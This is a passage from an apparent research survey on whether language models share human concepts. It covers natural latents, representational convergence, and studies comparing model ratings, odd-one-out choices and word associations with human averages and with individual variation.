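Exact natural latents are extremely rare. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* gives the example of Alice and Bob watching a room through cameras in opposite corners. The room's contents are roughly a natural latent over the two feeds, but 1% noise is enough to rule out an exact one. Suppose each feed shows only whether a light is on, and the feeds disagree 1% of the time. All four combinations of on and off can then occur, so a function of Alice's feed can always agree with a function of Bob's only if both are constant. The state of the light according to Alice's feed is still very nearly redundant, with an error of about 0.08 bits.

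*Two classical answers to what do two variables share* relates natural latents to two older measures from information theory. A perfectly redundant latent carries at most the Gács–Körner common information about the data, and a perfectly mediating one carries at least the Wyner common information. An exact natural latent exists only if these two amounts are equal. For most distributions they aren't, so any practical use of the theorem has to rely on the approximate version.

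The approximate version still holds when there are small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it can fail when the learners' predictions differ slightly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample involving a line that carries messages a million bits long. Suppose Nora is almost certain that the line works and the output matches the input, while Tom is almost certain that it is broken and the output is unrelated to the input. Because each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2<sup>50</sup>, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between predictions. Yet Nora's natural latent is the entire message, while Tom's is empty.

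Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but it corresponds to odds of 2<sup>50</sup> to 1, or about a million billion to one, so Nora and Tom hardly agree about the line in any ordinary sense. A commenter on the post doubts that learners with slightly different training data would differ in this way. The post partly repairs the problem with a bound for natural latents that a learner constructs by a particular method, but the bound weakens as the number of parts in the data grows.

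The assumption is easier to accept for limited topics, since Nora and Tom then only have to agree about the observations in question. Putnam's Oscar, living in 1750, and a modern chemist would predict very different results from passing a current through water, but nearly the same results from boiling it. Readers of the online version of *Natural Latents* hoped that a superintelligent machine's concepts would likewise correspond to ours wherever it predicted only slightly better than we do. One author agreed that this would follow if the theorem held for approximate agreement, but the theorem doesn't always hold in that case.

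A variant based on the shortest programs that generate the data avoids this problem, according to the same discussion. A related approach in *Toward Interoperability of Minimal Programs* starts with two programs that are both about as short as possible. Each produces an intermediate string, such as a library of useful routines, and then generates the data from it. A third program, also about as short as possible, can produce both strings and then generate the data from them. This result isn't yet a complete theorem, and real programs may not divide so neatly into separate pieces.

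### Shared learning machinery

The commenter who gave the teddy bear example thinks that shared learning machinery, rather than language, explains most of the agreement between people. Human brains have almost the same learning algorithm and similar surroundings, so they form similar latents before anyone speaks. On this view, there may be no better description of the latents than whatever a human brain produces. For example, "behind" implies someone looking at a scene from a particular place, "contaminate" implies someone with preferences, and people who talk about climbing the corporate ladder rely on their listeners to see the analogy. Another commenter adds that a word could have a huge number of possible meanings and still be easy to learn, if children and adults consider the same few meanings likely.

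The reply in the post's defense is that language is evidence about which latent variables people share. On this view, the objection largely holds for value-laden words and analogies, but not for "edge" or "behind". Researchers found that artificial networks trained on images also detect edges, so at least some visual concepts don't require a human brain.

If Nora and Tom understand each other because their brains are similar, that gives us little reason to expect the same of a language model, which learns differently. The theorem would be more useful here because it doesn't depend on how a learner arrived at its latents, but it does depend on the data. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* points out that latents belong to a particular environment, and that language models have mostly observed text written by people, not the physical world. Nora's idea of how a sandwich tastes could be like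 the lamp, visible only in a part of the data that the model never receives. One *Natural Latents* author also warns that anyone who tries to apply the theory directly to language models is probably very confused.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Other researchers have looked for convergence by comparing trained networks. In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the idea that as models grow and improve, their internal representations converge on one that reflects the statistical structure of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text.

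Much of the evidence comes from comparing which items different networks represent as similar. Suppose one network processes 1,000 photographs and another processes their captions. For each item, we list the ten others that each network represents most similarly to it. If the two lists for a photograph of a seal share four items, the overlap is 40%, and we average this over all the items. Huh and colleagues found that more capable models resembled each other more.

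Some of this increase may be an artefact of the method. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that similarity scores can rise just because models are larger or because researchers search more layers for a match. They corrected for this by shuffling the items to estimate what scores would arise by chance. After the correction, measures of overall similarity no longer rose much with scale, but the overlap between the models' sets of neighbours still did. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the models became more alike in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those items were.

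Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself may have removed the overall trend. They show that this can happen when researchers take the best match over many layers and then correct it for chance. They consider it an open question whether overall similarity grows. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the representations are converging to. Most of this work has used still images and text, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes networks that predict the results of actions as largely unexplored.

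Two networks could have a high overlap between neighbours without sharing a concept in the sense of content. Both could place hot dogs close to hamburgers and bratwurst while only one counts hot dogs as sandwiches. The overlap also doesn't show whether the conditions of the theorem hold, because it doesn't measure whether anything in the networks mediates between parts of the data or is redundant across them.

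*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the similarity may be spurious correlation, and argues that we need to know how a network uses its internal states before we can say what they represent. One way to find out is to alter the state that seems to stand for bread and see whether the network's answers about sandwiches change.

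## Experiments comparing models with the average person

Psychologists often have to find out which concepts someone has without being able to ask. A baby can't explain what a cup is, and a patient with brain damage may lose the word "cup" but still know how to use one. Researchers have invented many indirect tests for animals, infants and patients, and the talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* presents these as tools for studying AI systems.

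A language model is difficult to test because it will answer any question about cups, but people have written so much about cups that a good answer may show very little about the model's concepts. Psychologists also interpret a test using what they already know about whoever they are testing. For example, babies tend to look longer at what is new, so if a baby has watched a series of toy cats and then looks longer at a toy dog, psychologists conclude that the baby has noticed a different kind of thing. We know much less about why a model gives the answers it does, so its results are harder to interpret.

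Most of these experiments compare a model with a *human average*, which combines many people's ratings or judgements into one value per item. They mainly test conceptions, such as what people associate with justice, and reveal less about content.

### Ratings, odd ones out and similarity

The simplest method is to ask for ratings. Researchers make a *rating norm* by asking many people to rate many words on a scale, such as how exciting the word "humorous" is from 1 to 9, and publishing the average for each word. They can then give a model the same words and instructions and calculate the correlation between its ratings and the human averages.

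Another method is to show people three objects and ask which is the odd one out. The third object affects how people compare the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato, milk and a table, where the tomato and milk go together because both are food. If wine replaces the table, the milk may go with the wine instead. Participants don't have to say which feature they used. Someone choosing at random would pick any given object a third of the time.

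The best-known collection of such choices covers 1,854 everyday objects, which form about 1.06 billion possible sets of three. That is too many to test, so researchers collect a small sample and use a program to predict the rest. The program gives each object a score of zero or more on several dozen dimensions, and adjusts the scores until objects that people tend to pair score highly on the same dimensions. Researchers then look at the top-scoring objects on each dimension to name it. People's choices produced 66 useful dimensions. The names listed in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) include "food-related", "tubular", "weapon-related or danger-related" and "feminine (stereotypical)".

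Researchers can also compare whole patterns of similarity. Suppose Nora's ratings place pasta and noodles 1 unit apart, pasta and roses 6 apart, and noodles and roses 7 apart, while a model's ratings place the same pairs 3, 8 and 9 apart. The distances differ, but the pairs are in the same order, so the rank correlation between the two lists is 1. Rank correlation is useful when two systems use scales differently.

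People disagree with one another, so no model could predict every person's answer. Researchers estimate a *noise ceiling*, the best score any prediction could get given this disagreement, and judge models against it instead of 100%.

### Everyday objects

Two studies from 2025 report that models represent everyday objects much as people do. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a reverse dictionary task, in which a model reads a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and supplies the word, "moon". They mostly tested LLaMA3-70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024. It gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time after seeing one example of the task, and 89.5% after seeing 24.

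The researchers then tried to mislead the model by showing it the description they were about to ask about, paired with a wrong label such as a random string of letters. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples for other objects, it increasingly gave the right word. They conclude that the model infers a concept from its relations to other concepts and doesn't just look up descriptions. But the correct examples also show that the task is to name things, which may be enough for a model to ignore a label that is obviously not a name.

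The researchers also compared the model's internal states for different objects. Once there were about 24 examples, the pattern of similarities among these states was nearly the same whichever examples came first. Among 66 other open models, those that did well on the task had patterns similar to one another's, while those that did badly differed in various ways.

The researchers used the model's internal states to predict human judgements. The model's similarities between pairs of words had a rank correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. The model also predicted 52.4% of people's odd-one-out choices, against 43.5% for FastText. The best possible score is about 67%, so the model got a little over halfway from chance to that ceiling. However, the people had chosen between photographs, while the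 model had only text.

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave models the same odd-one-out task in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, when its main models were already old. ChatGPT-3.5 read the names and definitions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw photographs. Each model made about 4.7 million choices, to match the number collected from 12,340 people. The researchers then extracted 66 dimensions from each model's choices.

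| | Choices that the dimensions predicted | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 56.7% | 65.1% |
| Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | 63.4% | 73.8% |
| People | 64.1% | 67.2% |

These figures show how well each set of dimensions predicted further choices by the *same* model, or by people. They don't measure how often models and people agreed, so a model could score highly while choosing quite differently from people.

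Comparing the dimensions themselves gives better evidence of a match. Of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions, 31 correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension, as did 42 of Gemini's. The matching dimensions included ones for animals, food and vehicles. The 0.4 cutoff is fairly lenient, since at that correlation one dimension accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other.

Some human dimensions had no counterpart in the models, including "red", "white", "black" and "tubular". The models had narrower categories, such as headwear, livestock and frozen treats, where people seem to use broader ones. ChatGPT may lack colour dimensions because it was given definitions of the objects, and the definition of a kettle doesn't mention a colour, while a photograph of a red kettle shows one. Du and colleagues found that ChatGPT's choices became more like people's when it read descriptions of the photographs. But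 Gemini saw the photographs and still had no dimensions for red or black, though it did have dimensions for shape.

They also tried GPT-4, but on only 2,171 sets of three because of the cost. Clear differences from people remained.

### Smell, touch and movement

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares features that people can learn about from text with those that they mostly learn about through their bodies. The study used two published sets of human ratings, covering about 4,442 words. One set came from 829 people and the other from 3,500. Some scales measured emotion or how easily people can picture something, while others measured how much people experience something, such as a flower, through smell or movements of the torso.

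Four models rated the same words: GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learned only from text, and GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images. Their ratings correlated above 0.5 with the human averages on most of the scales that didn't concern the senses or movement. The correlations were considerably weaker on the scales that did.

The researchers also compared each model with individual people. For each scale, they checked whether the model's ratings were significantly less similar to a person's ratings than two people's ratings were to each other.

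| Number of scales on which the model was *not* significantly less similar | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, imagery and the like (7 scales) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6 scales) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5 scales) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's title therefore describes the other three models better than it describes GPT-4. When the researchers considered several scales together and compared patterns of similarity, the two OpenAI models did only slightly worse on the senses than on emotion and imagery, but much worse on movement. Google's models did much worse on both the senses and movement.

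Models trained on images did better on scales related to vision. This training may have caused the improvement, but GPT-4 was also newer than GPT-3.5 and generally more capable, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

The wording of the instructions also matters because, at least for excitement, the models were asked how exciting "human beings think each word is". A model can predict this correctly even if it would describe the word differently when the prompt doesn't mention human opinion, just as a sociologist can predict how teenagers will rate a song without hearing it the way they do.

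### Typical and untypical examples

People think some members of a category are better examples of it than others. For instance, they consider an orange a much more typical fruit than a squash. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make similar distinctions, using human ratings from the 1970s of 1,049 items in 34 categories. They examined more than 40 open models, from GPT-2 (2019) to recent Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They couldn't include closed models like GPT-5 because they needed access to the numbers inside each model.

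The first test used a program to sort the items into groups according to how close together a model represented them. Every model's groups matched the human categories better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the average was about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

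The models did much worse on typicality, with most showing a correlation with human ratings below 0.2. But the researchers calculated these correlations from *static embeddings*, the fixed numbers a model looks up for each word before any further processing, and didn't ask the models to rate anything. The low scores may therefore reflect this first step more than what a model could do with the word "squash" in a sentence.

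Shani and colleagues connect the two results by measuring how well different groupings trade simplicity against detail. Their measure of a grouping's complexity is

> log₂ *N* − (1/*N*) × Σ *n* log₂ *n*

where *N* is the number of items, *n* is the size of a group, and the sum runs over all the groups. If eight items form two groups of four, this gives 3 − 2 = 1 bit. One group of eight has a complexity of 0 bits, and eight groups of one have 3. The researchers add a penalty for groups whose members are far apart in the model's representation. A low total means that a grouping is simple and also keeps similar things together.

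The models' own groupings had lower totals than the human categories, and Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress meaning aggressively while people keep "inefficient" detail that makes their concepts flexible. This conclusion seems too strong. The 1970s data don't include the distances between concepts in people's minds, so the penalty has to use the models' distances, which are the same distances that the program minimized when it formed the models' groups. Human categories would almost certainly score worse on this measure even if they were perfectly efficient by people's own standard. The comparison does show that people's categories don't follow a model's distances exactly, but the first experiment had already shown that.

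### Abstract words

When people explain what abstract words such as "justice" mean to them, they often mention situations and feelings. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested whether 21 models do the same, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, three strong models from early 2026.

In the first experiment, each model listed four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model sorted these answers into four types: things people sense or do, feelings and other internal states, social matters, and associations with other words. If Nora listed a courtroom, a judge's robe, anger and fairness for "justice", most of her answers would come from experience, whereas "law, fairness, equality, rights" would be mainly verbal. For each type, the researchers calculated whether the nouns for which people gave many answers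 of that type were also those for which a model did. A second experiment used different words and types. In a third, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly they relate a word to taste, emotion or morality.

| Task | Best model's average correlation with people | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Listing properties, first experiment | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Listing properties, second experiment | 0.33 | 0.91 |
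| Rating words on given scales | 0.76 | 0.89 |

In the first experiment, the models listed far more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. They also resembled one another much more than they resembled people. Larger models did better on the ratings but not reliably better on the lists. Using a model to sort the answers doesn't seem to have caused the gap, since the average correlation rose by only 0.014 when people re-sorted the answers of three models.

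The human ceiling makes the gap in the lists look somewhat larger than it is, because it compares the averages of two groups of people, and a single person wouldn't match a group's average that closely. If each group had ten members, who differ from the average independently and by similar amounts, a ceiling of 0.97 would mean that one person's answers had a correlation of about 0.86 with the group's average. With fifty members, the correlation would be about 0.62. Both are well above 0.37, so the models probably differ from the average by more than most people do.

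Models may also represent these feelings without mentioning them first. In two small Gemma 3 models, Chlapanis and colleagues found internal features whose activity tracked people's ratings of emotion, social content and other dimensions, often with correlations between 0.6 and 0.8. Artificially strengthening the social feature in one of the models increased its share of social answers by 14.7 percentage points. Developers train assistants to give informative answers, which may make the models respond to a question about "justice" with a dictionary-like list. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but researchers might be able to test it by asking the same models to answer as a friend would in conversation.

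### Colours of words

People readily match colours to words, even words for things that have no colour. *Statistical or Embodied?* (Nadler, Guilbeault and colleagues, 2025) compared these associations across people with normal colour vision, colourblind people, painters and GPT-3.5. According to Stanford University's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* (2025), more than 500 men with normal vision and over 150 colourblind men chose from a dozen colours for terms such as "shame", "sociology" and the made-up word "gricker". GPT-3.5 answered each question more than 100 times.

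For each term, around 20% to 40% of people chose the same colour, compared with about 8% expected by chance. People and the model both most often chose blue for "math", though the model did so more consistently. For "gricker", people most often chose grey, while the model overwhelmingly chose green. Overall, the colourblind men's associations were closer to those of the other men than to the model's.

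Guilbeault argues in an interview for AIhub's *Statistical or embodied?* (2026) that if colourblind people relied only on patterns in language, their answers should have been closer to the model's. He concludes that they also draw on experience. This makes sense, but most colourblind people see many colours, so they can't show what someone would learn from language alone. People blind from birth would be a better test. Xu, Peng and colleagues mention studies in which people born with limited vision represented colour concepts much as sighted people do.

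The researchers also asked for the colour that was the *opposite* of a term. People most often chose pink as the opposite of "math", and GPT-3.5 most often chose purple. Guilbeault told Stanford University that the model's answers to such questions were often nonsensical. But it isn't clear why pink is a better answer here than purple, since neither is opposite blue on an ordinary colour wheel. The example shows at most that people agree on something the model hasn't picked up. The model also had trouble explaining unfamiliar metaphors, such as "it was a very pink party", an example given by USC Chan, the occupational therapy division of the University of Southern California.

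All of these results come from one model, now several years old, that learned only from text. Models vary a great deal in how they name actual colours. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) had 39 models choose an English colour term for each of 330 standard colours, given as numbers or, for models that could process images, as coloured squares. Many used simpler systems of colour names than English speakers do. Gemini 2.0 and a large version of Gemma 3 came close to the English pattern, and larger models with instruction tuning (training on sample requests and answers) generally did better.

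A model could do well on this task just by repeating what it has read about English colour names. To reduce this problem, the researchers gave four models made-up words such as "tovo" and "feglu", assigned to colours at random. Each model saw a sample of these pairs and then named all 330 colours. The researchers took a new sample from its answers, showed it to the model in a fresh session, and repeated the process many times. When people do this in a chain, the random assignments gradually turn into systems that resemble those of real languages. Some of these systems are simple and others distinguish colours more finely, but nearly all are efficient, meaning they convey about as much as possible for their complexity.

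All four models also produced efficient systems, but only Gemini 2.0 produced the same range of simple and complex ones as people do. Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 ended up with simple ones. Because the words were made up, the models couldn't copy English colour names, but they could still have grouped colours as English does and given the groups new labels.

### Why the results conflict

The same models can match people more or less closely depending on the task. In *The Grounding Gap*, the best correlation was 0.76 when models rated words on given scales, but 0.37 when they produced their own associations. A person might also leave out anger when listing what justice brings to mind, then rate justice as highly emotional, but their list would still resemble other people's. A study that uses only ratings will therefore tend to find a closer match than one that asks for free associations.

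The method researchers use to measure a model's similarity judgments can also affect how closely they match people's. When Du and colleagues asked Qwen2-VL, a small model that can process images, to pick the odd one out, its pattern of similarities correlated at 0.70 with people's. When they calculated the similarities directly from its internal representations of the images, the correlation was only 0.42. For the text model Llama 3.1, the two methods gave nearly the same correlation, 0.51 and 0.49. Shani and colleagues used only internal representations, which may be one reason their results on typicality look so poor.

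Comparisons with brain activity also give mixed results. Du and colleagues tested how well the dimensions from models and from people matched brain scans of people looking at photographs. ChatGPT-3.5's dimensions did about 60% as well as the human ones by one method and about 90% as well by another.

How well models match people also depends on what the words are about. Models do well at recognising that a lion is more like a tiger than a banjo, because people write a great deal about lions and banjos. They do less well at judging how much people experience a flower with their torso, which hardly anyone writes about. This may explain some of the conflict between the studies of objects and the study of ratings. But an object's colour and shape are easy to describe in words, so a lack of text can't be the whole reason why the models in Du and colleagues' experiment gave colour and shape so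 little weight.

Some of the disagreement is about which models do best. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave the same test to 77 open models, the largest with 42 billion parameters. Each model made 35,000 choices about which of 128 objects were more similar, such as whether a lion was more like a banjo or a car. The researchers built a map of the objects from each model's choices, then rotated and resized it to fit a map based on human choices as closely as possible.

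Instruction-tuned models fitted the human map significantly better than the others. Model size and training on images made little difference. The result for size conflicts with the reverse dictionary and colour-naming studies, where larger models generally did better. The result for images seems to conflict with the study of ratings, although answering questions like "Is a lion more like a banjo or a car?" may not require much visual knowledge.

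Instruction tuning might change how a model represents lions, and Studdiford and colleagues found that tuned models grouped objects into categories more clearly. But tuning also trains a model to follow directions such as "Respond only with the item name". A model without this training might represent lions in an equally human-like way and still do worse because it continues the question as text instead of answering it. Comparing the internal representations of both kinds of model, as well as their answers, would help to separate these explanations.

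Newer models may close some of the gaps. The ratings in *The Grounding Gap* are the closest to a repeat of the 2025 study of ratings, and its best model came within about 0.13 of the human ceiling. The scales and words were different, so we can't tell how much of this result reflects improvement. In the two small Gemma 3 models that the researchers examined closely, sensory ratings were still far below the human level. Even the models of 2026 listed properties very differently from people.

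### What the average conceals

The noise ceiling of 67% for odd-one-out choices comes from disagreement among people. Even a perfect prediction is right only about two thirds of the time, which means that about a third of people reject the most popular answer to a typical question. The researchers estimated the ceiling for a model by asking that one model the same question up to 25 times. ChatGPT-3.5's ceiling of 65% is close to the human one, but it reflects variation in a single model's answers rather than differences between individuals.

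A model that always gives the most popular answer would match the human average perfectly, but almost no individual would answer the way it does. Suppose people choose a colour for each of ten words, and for each word 30% of them choose the most popular colour. If people's choices for different words are unrelated, only about six people in a million would choose the most popular colour for all ten.

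Comparing a model with individuals, as Xu, Peng and colleagues also did, avoids part of this problem but creates another. Suppose each person's ratings combine a pattern that everyone shares with a personal part, and the two parts vary equally. Two people's ratings would then correlate at 0.5, while a model that gave only the shared pattern would correlate at about 0.71 with each person. By this test, the model would be more similar to both Nora and Tom than they are to each other, because its ratings have no personal part.

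## Whether models reproduce the differences among people

Suppose a word has three meanings, which 50%, 30% and 20% of people use, and each meaning leads to a different answer to a certain question. Two random people then give the same answer with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%. A model that always uses the most common meaning matches a random person 50% of the time. It agrees with people more often than they agree with one another, even though it never gives the answers of the other half.

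A model that chose a variant at random for each answer, in the right proportions, would reproduce the split but match a random person only 38% of the time. An experimenter who ranks models by their agreement with people will therefore prefer the model that never varies. The varied model wouldn't behave like a person either, because it would repeat its own answer only 38% of the time, whereas most people are fairly consistent. To reproduce the differences among people, a model would have to use one variant throughout while simulating one person and switch only when simulating someone else.

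### Simulated populations

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, looked for this pattern in ten open models with 7 billion parameters each. To simulate different people, they put a different text before each question. Some texts were *personas*, which assigned the model a race, gender, age, home town and occupation. Others were random sentences from Wikipedia, or the same sentences with their words scrambled. The researchers also raised the *temperature*, a setting that makes a model choose less probable words more often.

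One task was about colours. In an earlier experiment, people had chosen one of 88 colours for each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation", and had later done so again. The models gave two colour codes per word for each of 150 simulated people. For each word, the researchers compared the distance between a person's own two colours, *w*, with the average distance between different people's colours, *b*. Their measure of diversity is the average over people of

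> |*w* − *b*| / √2

If Nora's two colours for "obligation" are 10 units apart and different people's colours are 40 apart on average, she contributes 30/√2, or about 21. If her two colours are also 40 apart, she contributes 0, because her own answers differ as much as different people's do.

People scored 15.82 on this measure, higher than any of the models. The measure is imperfect because picking colours at random also raises the score, as two picks will sometimes be unusually close together or far apart. This may have inflated both the human and the model scores. But the models' lack of variety was also visible in the colours themselves. People chose many different colours for words like "optimism" and "fame", while the models kept to a few obvious ones, such as gold for "fame". For "skin", however, some models gave a wider range of skin tones than people did.

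The other task used Marti and colleagues' questions about which animals or politicians are more similar, and their method of clustering people. Murthy and colleagues report that the probability of more than one concept among people was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. These figures may be closer to the chance that two random people have different variants. They can't be the chance that a whole population has more than one variant, since Marti and colleagues found at least five for every animal. Most models scored well below people, and the models generally didn't show more diversity for politicians than for animals. Murthy and colleagues write in their abstract that no model reached human-like diversity, but on this task a few models without preference tuning did.

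The simulated people disagreed with each other at least as often as real people do, but their answers rarely formed clusters, so they behaved more like a model that chooses a variant afresh each time than like a population of individuals. Random and scrambled sentences increased diversity more than personas did, so a persona's effect on these models may have had little to do with the person it described.

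Murthy and colleagues also compared five pairs of models that differed mainly in whether developers had used preference tuning. The tuned models were generally less diverse. In the colour task, tuning lowered the diversity score by about 0.5. If that figure is in the same units as the human score of 15.82, tuning accounts for only a small part of the gap between models and people.

### When the variety disappears

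Larger and newer models also give very similar answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 96 requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", to 105 models, including GPT-6 and recent Claude models. Most models answered each request eight times. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees named, and "hammer" 95% of the tools.

For 20 of these categories, Parikh compared the models' answers with people's first answers in an older study. The most popular answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average and 36% of people's. In 14 categories, he also gave each model one vote and calculated the *effective number* of answers, which is roughly how many equally popular answers would produce the same variety. This number was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for people. The comparison is rough because the people were American students from around 2004 who had listed as many examples as they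 could.

In one category, people agreed much more than the models did. When asked for a country, 66% of the students named the United States, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and spread their choices over Japan, France, Canada and others. The students presumably thought of where they lived. A survey in another country would probably have found a different favourite, so even this agreement reflects a difference among people, one that models don't reproduce because they have no home country.

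Some models have stable habits of their own. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight attempts. But models that avoid the most popular answer mostly choose the same alternative. For example, mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. Asking for an unusual answer doesn't add much variety either. When Parikh asked an earlier group of 44 models for an *unusual* fruit, 44% of the answers were durian.

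Parikh tested saved copies of open models from different stages of training to find out when models become so alike. The table gives the share of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models.

| Stage of training | OLMo 3.1 32B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prediction only | 23% | 25% | 5% |
| After instruction tuning | 54% | 37% | 22% |
| After preference tuning | 58% | 43% | 19% |
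| After further reinforcement learning | 57% | 42% | 18% |

The largest change came with instruction tuning. This may explain why preference tuning made only a small difference in Murthy and colleagues' experiment, since nearly all the models they compared had already been through instruction tuning. But part of the change is that models learn to answer the question. Parikh examined the probabilities inside the models and found that those trained only on text prediction already ranked the eventual favourite first among the leading answers in 56% to 68% of categories, so instruction tuning mostly made existing favourites more dominant.

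A higher temperature can make a model's answers more varied, but it doesn't necessarily produce the variety found among people. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) reports that temperature had a large effect on models' free associations, but no tested model matched people's balance between common and unusual responses. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) compared people with simulated participants in a word-fluency task and found that every model's answers were much less varied than people's.

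### Personas

If random variation doesn't reproduce the differences among people, giving the model a better description of each person might. Researchers have tested this mostly with preferences and opinions, which aren't quite the same as concepts. But a persona that can't reproduce what a group prefers seems unlikely to reproduce what the group means by a word.

*Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) compared 30 choices by each participant with the choices of image-and-text models that had read a description of that participant. The description didn't bring the choices of any of the most advanced models closer to the participant's. The paper also examined 33 differences between groups of people. The comparison was fair in 22 cases, meaning the model detected what changed in the task, and the human difference was clear in 7 of those. The simulations reproduced none of the 7. Across all 33, the correlation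 between the human differences and the simulated ones ranged from −0.17 to 0.23.

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) tests whether personas of groups that disagree more in reality also differ more in their answers. The correlation between human and persona disagreement was weak or negative for every model on website ratings, and for most models on political opinions and moral dilemmas.

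Personas can exaggerate differences too, particularly when a model describes the person it is playing. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) counted words that distinguish a group in simulated self-descriptions. Models used fewer of these words when the prompt was written as an interview, or when it suggested the group through a name instead of stating it. In most cases, their descriptions also became more varied. So a model may have a character describe herself in stereotypes but make the same choices as everyone else.

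Even a perfect demographic persona couldn't distinguish Nora from Tom if they were the same age and had similar jobs in the same town. Murthy and colleagues suspect that such traits don't explain why people's concepts differ. A persona could instead include some of the person's own answers, and *Telling Is Not Seeing* concludes that examples carried information where the persona didn't. But a few examples may not be enough, since people's own definitions barely improved predictions of their choices in Durstewitz and Buehler's experiment.

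### What a speaker and a listener share

A model that fails to reproduce people's differences might still capture the meanings they share. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, studied this with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. They recorded the brain activity of a speaker retelling eight stories in Mandarin, and then of 22 listeners hearing the same stories, about an hour in total. The listeners answered 92% of the comprehension questions correctly.

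Twenty other people rated 766 nouns and verbs from the stories on ten dimensions: perception, movement, space, time, socialness, animacy, emotion, attention, causality and drive. Animacy is how closely a word relates to living things and what they do. Five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated the same words. For each set of ratings, the researchers estimated how the speaker's brain responded to words with high or low ratings, then used this estimate to predict the listeners' brain activity, accounting for the sound of the speech. Ratings should predict this activity well if they capture aspects of meaning that affect both the speaker's and the listeners' brains.

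Every model's ratings predicted the listeners' activity about as well as the human ratings did, and much better than random ratings. But the individual dimensions didn't contribute in the same way, and the patterns for animacy differed most from the human ones. Emotion had the least overlap with the human ratings. More capable models had greater overlap on most other dimensions, but not on emotion.

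Hong and colleagues conclude that models capture a substantial part of shared meaning but only partly capture animacy, emotion and socialness, which depend more on feelings and social interaction. The evidence about socialness is weaker, because only GPT-3.5's and GPT-4o's socialness ratings explained some brain activity that the human ratings didn't, whereas all five models' emotion ratings did.

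Low overlap is also not clearly a shortcoming. The researchers calculated overlap by dividing what the human ratings explained by what the human and model ratings explained together. A low value therefore means that the model's ratings helped predict something in the listeners' brains that the human ratings did not predict.

The emotion scale may have contributed to this result. The researchers converted it from a range of −6 to 6 to a range of 1 to 7, so a neutral word scored 4, which is higher than the average word scored on any other dimension. Since moments without a rated word scored 0, the emotion ratings also marked when the speaker was saying any rated word. The ratings themselves are simpler evidence of a gap, since more capable models agreed better with individual human raters on eight of the ten dimensions, all but emotion and animacy.

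The study is less informative about differences among people, because it used the average of 20 people's ratings and the brain activity of a single speaker. The strength of the match between speaker and listener did predict how well individual listeners understood the stories, and the models' ratings worked as well as the human ones for this prediction. But two listeners can understand a story equally well and still disagree about whether a character was kind.

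### Following one speaker's usage

People often deal with differences in usage by adjusting to each other, as Davidson describes. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reviews experiments on this. In one, partners who had to describe positions in a maze settled on a common way to describe them. People also form *conceptual pacts*, temporary agreements with a particular partner about how to think of something. A model that could do this could learn Nora's usage during the conversation instead of needing it in advance.

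Hua and Artzi (2024), in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, tested five models with a game in which a speaker describes one of four similar pictures and a listener picks it out. The same pictures come up six times. Human speakers gradually shorten their descriptions and keep the most useful words. Similarly, a patient may first ask a nurse for the back-pain medicine in the small blue bottle and later just ask for "back meds".

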